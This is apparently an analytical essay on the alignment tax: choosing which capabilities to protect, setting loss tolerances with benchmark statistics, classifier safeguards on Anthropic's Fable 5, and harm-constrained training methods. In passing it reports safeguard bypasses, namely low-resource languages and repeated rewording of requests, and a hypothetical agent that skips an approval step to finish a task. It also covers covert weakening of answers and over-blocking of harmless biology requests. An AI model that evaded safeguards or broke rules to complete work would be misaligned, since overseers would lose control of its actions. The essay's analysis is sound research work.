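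A model's ability to write convincing villains is also useful outside fiction, which strengthens the case for protecting it. The same ability lets a model play a scammer for someone learning to recognise scams, or argue a position it wouldn't take by default. Writers can create villains without a model, so losing the skill would matter less to them. A convincing villain needs motives, charm and a point of view, but seldom needs working instructions for a crime. Dierking and colleagues' experiment suggests that training towards one set of values can weaken this ability by accident, though it didn't test fiction. A developer could protect the ability by having readers judge whether the model's scenes are credible, and separately check that the scenes contain no usable instructions.

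Skill in a small language scores low on total benefit but high on nearly every other criterion. Its speakers have few substitutes, and the model's other skills are useless to a person who can't communicate with it. But safeguards often work worst in such languages, as the Swahili results show, so keeping the language also keeps a way around the model's safety training. Making the model forget the language would remove that workaround but would also deprive every honest speaker of its use. It is fairer to extend safety training to the language and test both safety and knowledge in it. Swahili is short of training text but has tens of millions of speakers, so a language short of both could fare worse.

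These cases suggest an order for applying the criteria. Severity of misuse should come first and decide whether a skill is protected, because convenience can't make up for a catastrophe. Developers can then rank the remaining skills by their benefit, the availability of substitutes, and how much depends on them. New tests should first cover skills that existing tests miss and that would be hard to restore, since losing those does the most damage before anyone acts. People will still disagree about how much weight a small group should get, and measurement can't settle that.

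### Who should decide

Developers now decide which skills to protect, often without treating it as a decision. They have the best information, because they can test how much protecting each skill reduces safety. But they have a commercial reason to favour skills that sell or that raise a model's position in published rankings. Zahraei and colleagues take no position on whether models should express the values in their surveys, but they object that "no one outside the pipeline was asked". Accuracy on the sensitive questions was 20 points lower for Algeria than for Palestine.

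Users know which losses hurt them, so a developer could let them vote or could learn from their ratings. But ordinary preference training can turn a narrow majority into near-unanimity. Suppose 55% of users prefer answer A and 45% prefer answer B. A standard reward model would give A a reward advantage of ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. If the reference model gives each answer half the time, the optimal model under a KL penalty with weight β gives A 88% of the time at β = 0.1 and 98% at β = 0.05. Dierking and colleagues propose that developers set a target for how often each view should appear, and raise the reward only while staying close to that target. This keeps training from crowding out minority views, but somebody still has to choose the target.

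People in the affected professions can write better tests than either group. Virologists know which facts a vaccine laboratory needs, and translators notice errors that automatic scoring misses. But they also have their own interests. A translator might prefer a model that translates badly, and a virologist might underrate the risk of a subject that careful people have handled safely.

Governments can represent people who never use the model but could die in an epidemic, and they can bind every developer at once. But they act slowly, and a list of protected skills written into law could be out of date within a year. Some would also misuse this power. For example, a state that suppresses a minority language is unlikely to ask developers to protect models' skill in it.

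No single group has both the knowledge and the right incentives, so it makes sense to divide the work. Governments could set the few prohibitions that concern mass harm, and professions and language communities could write tests for the skills they know. Developers would still choose how much weight each skill gets, but they could publish the list and the weights before training and report every score afterwards. A community whose skill has a weight of zero could then object before the update, while the training is still easy to change.

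## How tolerance thresholds are chosen in practice

After choosing which skills to protect, a developer must decide how much loss to accept in each. In Niu and colleagues' formulation, this limit is the tolerance ε. They describe it as a small number that the researcher chooses, but they never give it a value. The ε of 0.2 listed among their settings is a different quantity, which limits how far a single reinforcement learning update can move the model.

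### What stands in for ε

Two other settings of their projection method, NSPO, hold the losses down: the number of sampled examples, which is 1,000, and the eigenvalue cut-off, which is 0.0005. If K holds the sampled inputs to a layer, Δ is the change to its weights and λ is the cut-off, then

‖ΔK‖² ≤ λ‖Δ‖²

The left side is the total squared change in the layer's outputs on the sample, and ‖Δ‖² is the total squared change in its weights. The bound limits changes to one layer's outputs on 1,000 examples, and nobody has a formula for converting that limit into benchmark points. The effect of the cut-off also depends on how much text is sampled. KKᵀ sums over all the sampled tokens, so doubling the amount of similar text doubles the eigenvalues, and the same 0.0005 cut-off then rules out more directions.

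Niu and colleagues compared several cut-offs by average safety score and average general score. Smaller cut-offs protected general skills better but weakened the safety training, and larger ones did the opposite. They recommend a moderate value, so their tolerance is, in effect, whatever loss of general skills occurred at that value.

They summarise the loss as within 1% on the vast majority of tests and at most 2.67%. Their scores for Llama3-8B-Instruct don't quite fit that summary. In the table, SuperGPQA contains graduate-level questions, OlympiadBench contains olympiad problems, and AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers the model's answer to one from an older model, Alpaca-7B.

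| Test | Before | After NSPO | Change in points | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 63.79 | 63.64 | −0.15 | −0.2% |
| SuperGPQA | 23.18 | 22.47 | −0.71 | −3.1% |
| AlpacaEval | 96.15 | 93.23 | −2.92 | −3.0% |
| GSM8K | 75.44 | 76.42 | +0.98 | +1.3% |
| MATH | 27.55 | 27.10 | −0.45 | −1.6% |
| OlympiadBench | 5.70 | 5.00 | −0.70 | −12.3% |
| LiveCodeBench | 13.37 | 13.43 | +0.06 | +0.4% |

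The AlpacaEval loss exceeds the stated maximum in both points and percentages. Every other loss is below 1 point, but scores on four of the seven tests fell by more than 1% of their starting value. The OlympiadBench score fell by 12%, because the model solved only 57 problems per thousand to begin with and then solved 7 fewer. Losses can also look small when the starting score is near 100. On AlpacaEval, the share of comparisons that the model failed to win rose by three quarters, from 3.85% to 6.77%. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct lost much less. None of its scores fell by more than 0.04 points, and its OlympiadBench score rose by 1.2 points.

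The winning method can depend on whether the tolerance applies to the average score or to each test. BFPO, one of the rival methods in the paper, learns from both helpfulness and safety judgements. Averaged over the seven safety tests, the original Llama gave harmful answers 7.7% of the time, the BFPO version 6.7% and the NSPO version 3.1%. BFPO lost at most 0.24 points on any general test. NSPO lost 0.56 points on the average of the seven general tests, so it qualifies under a 1-point tolerance on the average and wins on safety. If the same tolerance applies to each test, NSPO fails on AlpacaEval and BFPO wins. If the tolerance for each test is 3 points, NSPO qualifies and wins again.

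Other papers use adjectives instead of a numerical threshold. *Alignment Pretraining* calls its 4-point gap marginal, and *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* calls its loss of reasoning slight, although that loss included nearly 17 points on school mathematics. Chen and colleagues come closer to a rule by prohibiting any clear drop in a general score, but how large a drop must be to count as clear depends on the test's precision.

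### What a benchmark can detect

A benchmark is a sample of possible questions. If a model's true accuracy is p and the test has n questions, the standard error, or typical gap between measured and true accuracy, is √(p(1 − p)/n). At 70% accuracy, this is about 0.4 percentage points for 14,000 questions, roughly the size of MMLU, and about 1.3 points for 1,300 questions, roughly the size of GSM8K.

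A loss is the difference between two scores, and both contain error. If a researcher treats the errors as independent, the standard error of the difference is √2 times that of a single score, or 0.55 points on the larger test and 1.8 points on the smaller one. A difference usually has to be about twice its standard error before chance is an unlikely explanation, so the researcher could miss a 3-point loss on the smaller test.

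A paired comparison does better. Both models answer the same questions, so an unusually hard set lowers both scores, and the researcher can look only at the questions where the models differ. If the old model alone is right on a share b of the questions and the new model alone on a share c, the loss is b − c, with a standard error of

√((b + c − (b − c)²) / n)

Suppose b, the share of questions that only the base model answers correctly, is 4%, and c, the share that only the aligned model answers correctly, is 3%. The loss is then 1 percentage point, with a standard error of 0.73 points on 1,300 questions and 0.22 points on 14,000. Detecting a true 1-point loss 80% of the time would take about 33,000 questions if the two models' scores were treated as independent, but only about 5,500 if their answers were paired by question.

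Pairing helps less if training changes many answers. If a model loses 15 right answers in a hundred and gains 15 others, as in the earlier example, the standard error on 1,300 questions is 1.5 points, not much better than without pairing. Pairing also can't make a very small test precise. AIME24 has only 30 problems, so the drop from 40% to 30% in Huang and colleagues' reasoning model after SafeChain training was a difference of three problems.

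Niu and colleagues report their scores with plus-or-minus figures, which they describe as standard deviations over three runs. For Qwen on GSM8K, however, all ten figures match, to two decimal places, the standard error for a test of 1,319 questions, the usual size of GSM8K. On MATH, the original Llama's figure of 0.05 is too small to be this kind of standard error, which would be 0.4 even if the test used all 12,500 problems in the dataset. The table therefore seems to mix uncertainty from the choice of questions with variation between runs. Readers can't tell from it how much the GSM8K result would vary if someone repeated the training.

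If the AlpacaEval figures are standard errors, Llama's drop of 2.92 points is about 2.4 times the standard error of the difference. With 14 comparisons across two models, a drop that extreme would occur in at least one of them by chance about 10% of the time. The loss is probably real, but another run would help check it.

### A margin fixed in advance

When medical researchers test whether a new antibiotic with milder side effects works nearly as well as the usual one, they follow the standard practice of setting a non-inferiority margin before the trial. This is the largest loss of benefit they would accept in exchange for the milder side effects, and they have to justify it. Finding no significant difference wouldn't be enough to show that the new drug works nearly as well, because a trial with ten patients would almost never find one.

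The justification for the margin starts from the usual drug's benefit. If the drug cures 85% of patients and 55% would recover untreated, its benefit is 30 percentage points. A margin of 30 points would allow a drug that does nothing to pass, while a margin of 10 requires the new drug to keep at least two thirds of the benefit. The new drug passes only if the whole 95% confidence interval for the loss in cure rate lies below the margin.

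A developer could apply the same rule to safety training. If d is the measured loss and SE its standard error, the model passes when

d + 1.96 × SE < ε

The next table assumes a measured loss of 0.4 points, a tolerance of 1, and models that differ on 7% of the questions.

| Questions | Standard error | Largest plausible loss | Statistically significant loss? | Within the tolerance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
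| 1,300 | 0.73 | 1.8 | No | Not shown |
| 14,000 | 0.22 | 0.8 | No | Yes |
| 100,000 | 0.08 | 0.6 | Yes | Yes |

A researcher who only checks for a significant loss is more likely to report none when the test is small. A small test makes the non-inferiority rule harder to pass, so the developer has a reason to measure carefully. The last row shows a loss that is certainly real but still acceptable.

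By this standard, Niu and colleagues' results for Qwen are good but less conclusive than they look. If we treat the two MMLU scores as independent, the largest plausible loss is 0.97 points, just inside a tolerance of 1 point. On GSM8K the score rose by 0.31 points, but a loss of up to 2.6 points remains plausible. A paired analysis of the same answers would probably narrow both ranges without new evaluation runs.

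The drug example also suggests setting the tolerance for each skill as a fraction of the model's score above guessing. Guessing scores 25% on average on a four-option test, so a model that scores 30% has only 5 points of measurable skill, and a 5-point tolerance would allow it to lose all of them. Qwen-3-8B scores 42.72 on Swahili questions, which is 17.7 points above guessing. A 1-point tolerance would allow it to lose about 6% of that skill, compared with 2% of its skill in English. A fractional tolerance would allow the same proportional loss in both languages. How large the fraction should be depends on how much the extra safety is worth, and no statistical rule can determine that.

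Two difficulties carry over from medicine. A poor test can make two models look equal when they aren't, for example if both score 99% on it. And if an update must pass a test of every skill, each test has to be large. A harmless update with an 80% chance of passing each of seven independent tests will pass all seven only 21% of the time.

### From lost points to rerouted requests

When a company relies on safety classifiers instead of retraining, some requests get a weaker answer, so the natural measure of loss is the share of requests affected.

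Anthropic's Fable 5 is the best-documented case. A probe monitors the model's internal activity on all traffic and sends suspicious cybersecurity traffic to a second classifier, which helps decide whether to block it. Anthropic's own apps notify users whenever a request falls back to Opus 4.8. Developers using the API get a refusal with a reason unless they have set up a fallback.

In its launch announcement, Anthropic said that the safeguards trigger in under 5% of sessions on average. It presented this figure as an early measurement and did not commit to a limit. In Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the company's head of product management, Dianne Penn, acknowledged that some legitimate scientific and security work would go to the weaker model.

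The 5% also includes both dangerous requests and false positives, which are harmless requests flagged by mistake. Suppose one session in a thousand is dangerous and the classifiers catch every one. Among 10,000 sessions, they would flag up to 500, of which 10 would be dangerous. If they flagged 500, their precision, the share of flagged sessions that are dangerous, would be 2%.

An average over all sessions is a poor guide to any one profession. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line programming tasks, 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts triggered a fallback to Opus 4.8, according to Anthropic's system card. Mythos 5 has the same weights without those safeguards, which makes it an unusually clean comparison. In the same card, Mythos 5 scored 88.0, Fable 5 scored 84.3, and Opus 4.8 scored 82.7. If Opus 4.8 had done a random fifth of the tasks, the score would have fallen by about 1 point, so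 the 3.7-point loss is larger than expected. Changing models halfway through a task may lower the score further, or the flagged tasks may be ones where Opus 4.8 is especially weak. The loss could also be due to chance, since each score averages 445 attempts and the difference would have a standard error of about 2.3 points if these attempts were independent. On SWE-bench Pro, another programming test, the safeguards lowered the score by only 0.3 points.

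### What biologists and security staff lost

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) states that the company chose to launch the model with almost all biology queries blocked rather than delay the release by weeks or months to refine the classifier. This heavily affected biologists, and it blocked questions about lab results or symptoms along with attempts to design a virus.

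The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, argues that users should compare Fable 5 with Opus 4.8, which they could still use on the old terms. By that standard, biologists lost nothing they already had. Compared with Mythos 5, they missed a modest gain on one test and perhaps a large one in practice. On the hard part of BioMysteryBench, a biology benchmark, Mythos 5 scored 46.1 and Opus 4.8 scored 40. In an exercise on protecting crops from an engineered fungus, pairs of one biologist and one AI specialist spent 16 hours using Mythos 5 to produce plans that expert graders thought would take 72.5 working days without AI tools. Opus 4.8 would have provided some of that speed, but the exercise didn't measure how much.

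The August update reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's tests, mostly by letting through everyday health and educational questions. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. To show why dangerous and beneficial research are hard to separate, the company cites the blood-pressure drug captopril, whose developers began by isolating components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. It also offers verified life scientists access with looser safeguards.

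For security staff, the limits became tighter before they loosened. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how Amazon researchers got the model to identify software flaws despite its safeguards. The US government responded on June 12 with export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone. Anthropic then found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws, so by its own account the incident had exposed no dangerous ability unique to the model. It still trained a new classifier, which blocked the technique over 99% of the time but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Access returned on July 1.

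According to the same post, Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to catch some requests that are probably harmless. With this "safety margin", an attacker who gets slightly past the boundary still reaches only harmless material. Anthropic made the margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

Opus 5, released later in July, had narrower restrictions. According to Anthropic's system card, its safeguards match Fable 5's, except that Opus 5 may search source code for flaws. Searching compiled programs for flaws stayed blocked because attackers do this more often. SecurityWeek reported that penetration testing and writing exploits also stayed blocked, and that Anthropic expected about 85% fewer interventions than on Fable 5. This forecast for Opus 5 is separate from the 85% cut in Fable 5's biology fallbacks. If it applied to the full 5% of sessions, the rate would fall to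 0.75%.

A defender who reviews source code therefore gained a good deal from Opus 5, while one who tests a company's live network gained little. Anthropic chose a wider margin again for the stronger Fable 5.1, whose classifiers trigger more often than those on Opus 5 but produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch. Anthropic accepts a greater loss of usefulness when the underlying model is more dangerous, which is easier to defend than using one tolerance for every model. But it has reported the resulting losses without stating how large a loss would be too large.

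### The hidden limits of June 2026

Fable 5 launched on June 9 with another set of limits, which users would not see. They covered work on frontier language models, such as building pretraining systems or designing AI chips. When the safeguards detected such a request, Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic would make the answer less effective. It could do this by changing the prompt, steering the model's internal activity or adding a small set of trained parameters. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. Anthropic described the limits deep in a 319-page system card, and Willison (2026) drew attention to them in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*.

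Anthropic said it worried that Fable 5 could help other developers build equally powerful systems with weaker safeguards. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to build competing models, but a ban would not stop the developers most willing to break it. Weakening the model's answers was also technically difficult. Anthropic reports in the system card that early prototypes caused repeated failures in the model's reasoning, accompanied by signs of distress, but that the launched version did not increase those signs.

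Objections began within hours. Goldman (2026) collected many of them in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic researcher, feared that the limits would affect people developing AI for cancer or Alzheimer's disease. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the policy strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behavior.

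Many critics objected mainly to the secrecy. In *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, published on Interconnects, the open-model researcher Nathan Lambert found the visible cyber and biology filters frustrating but within Anthropic's rights, and thought the hidden filters were what did the damage.

Anthropic quickly reversed course. By the evening of June 10, it had told reporters it would make the limits visible, and it apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". A spokesperson also acknowledged in The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* that the safeguards had been too stringent. On June 11, the company revised the system card to say that flagged requests about frontier model development would now go to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as flagged biology requests did. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’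 AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of restriction.

### Precision against disclosure

Anthropic warned that visible limits would produce more false positives. Attackers who see a notice know which wording failed and can try another. If each new wording of a forbidden request has an independent 5% chance of getting past the classifier, an attacker who sees every failure and tries 20 wordings has a 64% chance of getting through. To bring that down to 10%, the developer has to cut the chance for each wording to about 0.5%, which means catching many more requests that merely resemble forbidden ones. With hidden limits, the attacker gets 20 plausible answers and doesn't know which are weakened, so the developer can catch fewer of those similar requests.

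This protection is also limited, because a well-funded AI company can run the code that Fable 5 writes and measure whether it works. Secrecy would be more likely to mislead students and small laboratories that can't check the code, and Anthropic had less reason to worry about those users.

Hidden limits also affect people whose requests were never flagged. Here thezvi offers a useful comparison, with numbers chosen for illustration. Suppose that disclosure makes the safeguards trigger ten times as often, but that under secrecy the users behind 3% of requests worry about sabotage. Per million requests, the two policies look like this:

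| | Hidden limits | Visible fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Requests that get a weaker answer | 300 | 3,000 |
| Users who learn that it happened | None | All of them |
| Requests whose answers users have reason to doubt | 30,000 | None |

The visible policy weakens more answers, but a user who gets a notice can appeal or turn to another model. Under the hidden policy, a researcher whose training code runs badly can't tell an ordinary mistake from a deliberate one. If each check takes half an hour, checking 30,000 doubtful answers takes 15,000 hours, nearly all of it spent on answers that were not deliberately weakened.

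Disclosure can also make classifiers more precise over time, because users can only report mistaken flags they know about. When Anthropic made the limits visible, it asked users for these reports so that it could tune the classifiers. With hidden limits, outsiders could not check the 0.03% estimate, and many critics assumed the true figure was higher. Hidden limits would also have spoiled capability tests, since an evaluator who gave Fable 5 a problem in model training would not have known whether a poor answer reflected the model's skill or the safeguard.

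Verifying users, as in the factory example, would also ease the tradeoff, because a company could use a narrower classifier for verified users only. This would work better for biology and cybersecurity than for frontier model development, where the verified professionals are often the competitors Anthropic wants to keep out.

In defence of Anthropic, thezvi notes that every AI company already inhibits some of its models' answers in ways that users can't see, often through training whose effects the company doesn't fully understand. The comparison is partly fair, but weakening particular users' answers on purpose is worse than doing so by accident. A developer can notify users when a classifier intervenes, but if safety training has made a model slightly worse at Swahili, no single event triggers a notice, so users will find out only if the developer publishes the scores from before and after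 the training.

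## Making safety the constraint instead

A tolerance limits how much capability a model may lose but not how much harm remains. A developer can instead set a maximum acceptable level of harm and make the model as useful as possible within that limit.

### A harm limit and its price

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, applied this idea to preference training. They asked people to compare answers separately for helpfulness and for harm. From the helpfulness comparisons they trained a reward model, r, and from the harm comparisons a cost model, c, which gives positive scores to harmful answers and negative scores to harmless ones. In the notation of a later paper, *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025), their problem is

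maximise E[r(x, y)] subject to E[c(x, y)] ≤ d

where d is the harm limit. They solve it with the Lagrangian

L(π, λ) = E[r(x, y)] − λ(E[c(x, y)] − d)

The multiplier λ, which is never negative, acts as a price, so each unit of harm costs the model λ units of reward. Training alternates between improving the model at the current price and adjusting the price:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(E[c(x, y)] − d))

Here η is a step size. The multiplier λ rises while harm is above the limit and falls while harm is below it. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) describes this as the standard update, and Dai and colleagues use a version that adjusts the logarithm of λ.

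With the four invented models, a harm limit of 1% and a step size of 0.01, the penalty weight starts at zero, and A is best because it has the highest capability score. A's harm rate of 20% is 19 points over the limit, so the weight rises to 0.19. B is now best, with 79.5 − 0.19 × 5 = 78.55 against 76.2 for A. B is 4 points over the limit, so the weight rises by 0.04 a step and reaches 0.63 after 11 more steps. C then narrowly beats B, and the weight stops changing because C exactly meets the limit.

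Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, an early open chat model, and ran three rounds of this training, collecting new attack prompts before the second and third. The share of harmful answers on their test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and people also judged the final model more helpful. In a separate comparison, they tried seven fixed weights on harm, from 0.01 to 100. Very low and very high weights sacrificed one goal to the other, and even the moderate weights of 1 and 2 did worse than the adjustable weight, λ. In theory, a fixed weight equal to the final value of λ should lead to the same best model, so the advantage must come from the path training took or from the gaps between the seven weights.

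Their limit applies to the average cost, not the share of harmful answers. They wanted every answer to have a cost of zero or less, but reinforcement learning can't easily enforce that. In the later rounds they set the limit at −3, which a model could meet even if one answer in ten had a cost of +15, as long as the other nine were at −5. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes follow-up methods that address this weakness. One seeks a guarantee that holds with high probability, and another constrains the whole distribution of costs.

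### Setting the price directly

Adjusting the penalty for harm during reinforcement learning is complicated, so some methods fix it in advance. *BSO* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) subtracts a penalty C from the reward of every harmful answer. Under the usual KL penalty, this multiplies each harmful answer's weight by exp(−C/β). In the earlier example of a harmful request at β = 0.5, setting C = 2 would lower the chance of a harmful answer from 3.3% to 0.06%.

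Their method learns from pairs of answers, as DPO does, and needs no separate reward or cost model. If only one answer in a pair is harmful but people found it more helpful, the method swaps the labels so that training favours the safe one. If both are harmful, it drops the pair.

Nguyen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B and Llama-3.2-3B, which takes under an hour on one H200 chip. On both models, BSO did better on helpfulness and harmlessness than Safe RLHF and three other methods, though its advantage was smaller on Llama. They report these results in charts without exact scores. The scoring models and training data both come from the Safe RLHF project. They didn't test mathematics or general knowledge, so the results provide little evidence about the alignment tax on benchmarks.

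They also tried eight penalties from 5 to 50 on the Qwen model. A penalty of 30 gave the best balance, while penalties of 40 or more reduced helpfulness without making the model safer. An exact solution could not behave this way. Suppose one model is best at price w₁ and another at a higher price w₂, with capabilities s₁ and s₂ and harm rates h₁ and h₂. Then

s₁ − w₁h₁ ≥ s₂ − w₁h₂  and  s₂ − w₂h₂ ≥ s₁ − w₂h₁

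Adding these inequalities gives (w₂ − w₁)(h₁ − h₂) ≥ 0, so a higher penalty never leads to more harm. If harm stays the same, the second inequality shows that capability can't fall. The poor results at high penalties therefore suggest that training failed, which fits the paper's warning that large penalties make its calculations unstable.

### Prices that nobody stated

A developer who sets a tolerance also decides, usually without noticing, how much capability to give up for less harm. Let w be the number of capability points someone would give up to lower the harm rate by one percentage point. B is better than A if 15w is more than 0.5, C is better than B if 4w is more than 2.5, and D is better than C if 0.9w is more than 7.

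| Tolerance | Model chosen | Harm limit that picks the same model | Price at which it is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | 20% | Below 0.03 |
| 1 | B | 5% | 0.03 to 0.63 |
| 3 | C | 1% | 0.63 to 7.8 |
| 10 | D | 0.1% | Above 7.8 |

Choosing a tolerance of 1 therefore makes sense only if one percentage point of harm is worth less than 0.63 capability points. A developer who chooses it wouldn't give up one point of capability to prevent 16 harmful answers per thousand harmful requests. Few people would adopt that policy without first asking what the 16 answers contain.

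The same calculation works on published results. Huang and colleagues' reasoning model had an average accuracy of 63.40 and a harmful score of 60.40. SafeChain training lowered these to 56.31 and 30.80, and DirectRefusal lowered them to 32.49 and 0.80. Going from the original model to SafeChain loses 0.24 points of accuracy for each point taken off the harmful score, and going from SafeChain to DirectRefusal loses 0.79. Someone willing to give up 0.5 points of accuracy per point of harm should choose SafeChain, and someone willing to give up 1 point should choose DirectRefusal, even though it nearly halves the original model's accuracy.

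A single weight on harm also treats all harms as equally bad. The test behind those scores counted a request for a Spanish swear word as harmful, but preventing that answer matters much less than preventing help with a pathogen. A developer can set a separate limit for each kind of harm, and each limit then has its own multiplier.

### When the two problems agree

If a model on the Pareto frontier has harm rate h and capability s, a harm limit of h and a capability floor of s both select it, because no model is more capable without doing more harm or less harmful without being less capable. Limiting harm and limiting capability loss therefore trace the same frontier if both use the same measures, but in practice they often use different ones. Safe RLHF maximises a learned prediction of which answers people find helpful, while a limit on capability loss usually protects benchmark scores, so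 a model's predicted helpfulness could rise while its benchmark scores fall.

Ranking models by accuracy minus a weighted harmful score can miss part of the frontier. Qwen-32B-instruct, the model that Huang and colleagues' reasoning model came from, had an accuracy of 40.76 and a harmful score of 16.70. If the choice is between it and the three versions of the reasoning model, a harm limit of 20 selects Qwen, because only DirectRefusal is also below the limit and it is less accurate. But no weight on harm selects Qwen. SafeChain beats it when the weight is low, DirectRefusal beats it when the weight is high, and the two ranges overlap. Sending some requests to SafeChain and the rest to DirectRefusal could match Qwen's harmful score with an accuracy of about 45, but few developers would want a product whose safety depends on which model a request is randomly sent to.

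Even where both approaches pick the same model, better methods lead to safer models under a tolerance and more capable ones under a harm limit. Suppose a new method produces a model with 1% harm and a score of 79. A developer with a tolerance of 1 would move to it from B, cutting harm from 5% to 1% and losing half a point of capability. A developer with a harm limit of 1% would move to it from C, gaining 2 points of capability with no change in harm.

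A harm limit also needs no baseline. If all four invented models are available, a developer with a limit of 1% would choose C whichever model it started from, so the limit avoids the status quo bias that a tolerance can produce. But a harm limit allows any loss of capability. With a limit of 0.1%, the developer would choose D, which is 10 points below A, and according to the adoption argument, customers might then leave for a less safe rival.

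Sometimes no model meets the limit. This can't happen with a tolerance, because the starting model always qualifies. With a harm limit of 0.05%, all four invented models fail, and the multiplier keeps rising past 7.8. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that the constrained problem and its version with multipliers are equivalent if at least one policy (a way of choosing actions) is strictly below every limit. Without such a policy, a very high multiplier pushes the model towards refusing everything. A developer could instead take the failure as a reason not to release any of the models.

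### What a biased scorer does

Errors in measuring harm matter more when harm is the constraint. Suppose an automatic scorer misses four harmful answers in five. B's harm rate of 5% looks like 1%, so B meets a 1% limit and is chosen, and users get 50 harmful answers per thousand harmful requests instead of 10. With a tolerance, the same scorer would still rank the models in the same order of safety, so the choice wouldn't change. A constant error cancels when a tolerance is used to compare two scores from the same test, but not when a single score is compared with an absolute limit.

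Han (2026) worked out in *Safety as a Budget* how this kind of bias shifts the limit that training enforces. If the scorer's estimates are too high by b on average, training that settles at a limit of ε actually enforces ε − b. Han trained Qwen3-VL-2B, a small model that reads images as well as text, with a 10% limit on harmful help for harmful requests and a 10% limit on refusals of harmless ones. The model was refusing 2% of harmless requests, but the scorer's estimate was 18%. The real limit on refusals was therefore 10 − 16 = −6%, which no model can meet. The penalty for refusing kept rising and pushed the model towards answering, against the pressure from the harm limit.

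Another problem is that the usual form of GRPO rescales the rewards within each group of answers, which cancels the effect of the penalty weight λ. Suppose two answers have harm probabilities of 0.2 and 0.6, and each answer's reward is 1 − (1 + λ)p, where p is its harm probability. With λ = 0, the rewards are 0.8 and 0.4. With λ = 3, they are 0.2 and −1.4. After subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation, both pairs become +1 and −1, so raising λ has no effect on this prompt.

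Han corrected the scorer using a few hundred labelled answers and rescaled the rewards while keeping the penalty for violating the safety constraint. The table shows the share of harmful answers to about 1,000 adversarial prompts. Results for trained models are averages over three runs.

| Version | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Before training | 17.1% |
| Standard GRPO with no limits | 8.9% |
| Limits, with the price kept but the scorer uncorrected | 7.6% |
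| Limits, with both corrections | 4.8% |

The final version refused at most 2% of 400 harmless requests, and its score on a general test of image understanding hardly changed. Instructing the original model to decline harmful requests lowered harm to 5.0%, but it then refused 25% of a set of 100 harmless requests, compared with 4% for the trained model. A limit on harm alone would allow this increase in refusals, so Han's limit on refusals is also needed.

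The limits applied to the training prompts and didn't carry over to every new kind of attack. On HADES, a set of attacks hidden in images, which Han had not used in training, the final version gave harmful answers 12.8% of the time. This was well below the 28.9% with standard GRPO but still above the 10% limit.

Han also tested, with a different scorer, whether fixing the multiplier λ at its final value could replace the limit. In one run λ peaked at about 2 and settled at 1.42. Training with λ fixed at 2 gave a harm rate of 8.1%, close to the 7.6% with the limit. Fixing it at 1.42 gave 12.0%, about the same as having no limit. So λ at the end of training is a poor guide to the multiplier that produced the result, and it doesn't measure how much developers value safety.

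Low limits are also hard to check. If a model gives no harmful answers to n test prompts, its true rate of harmful answers could still be about 3/n. Showing that a model meets a limit of 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 prompts with no harmful answers, and those prompts would have to resemble what attackers will try.

### Strict priority

Some developers prefer to rank safety above usefulness outright. In September 2026, Microsoft AI published a draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* for its in-house models. According to Bishop's *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* (2026), the draft bars the models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that it ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, and that a model must fail a task rather than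 work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training.

Suppose an agent has to repair a program by midnight and can finish in time only by skipping an approval step. Under the draft, it should report that it couldn't finish. A benchmark that counts only finished tasks would score this as a failure. If an agent completes 80 of 100 tasks, three of them by breaking rules, a version that follows the rules might complete 77. A standard that allows a drop of at most 1 percentage point would reject the version that follows the rules.

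The main objection to strict priority is that it ignores usefulness whenever two models differ even slightly in safety. It selects D over C, and would select a model that refuses everything over D. It would also give up any amount of medical help to lower the harm rate from 0.1% to 0.09%. Two measured harm rates are almost never exactly equal, so usefulness would hardly ever count. Microsoft's draft avoids the worst of these results because it applies to rules that a model can either follow or break. An agent can always follow a ban on resisting shutdown, and on most tasks doing so doesn't make it less useful.

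Weighing costs and benefits avoids these extremes but requires good estimates. Suppose that skipping the approval step saves $700 and does $1,000 of damage on average. An agent's estimates of the damage are correct on average, but half are $500 and half are $1,500. It skips the step whenever its estimate is $500, and loses $300 on average each time. An agent with a strict rule never makes this mistake. It is also harder to manipulate, which is one reason Siddiqui and colleagues favour absolute prohibitions.

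A harm limit rules out any model that exceeds it, however useful, but gives no credit for reducing harm further once a model meets it. With a limit of 1%, a model with 1% harm and a usefulness score of 77 beats one with 0.1% harm and a score of 76.9, though almost everyone would prefer the second. A developer could fix this by keeping the limit and also subtracting a penalty from the score for harm below it. Strict rules suit the few severe or irreversible harms, as well as actions that would stop people from correcting the system, while penalties suit the many mild and common harms.

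### Keeping alignment fixed while capabilities grow

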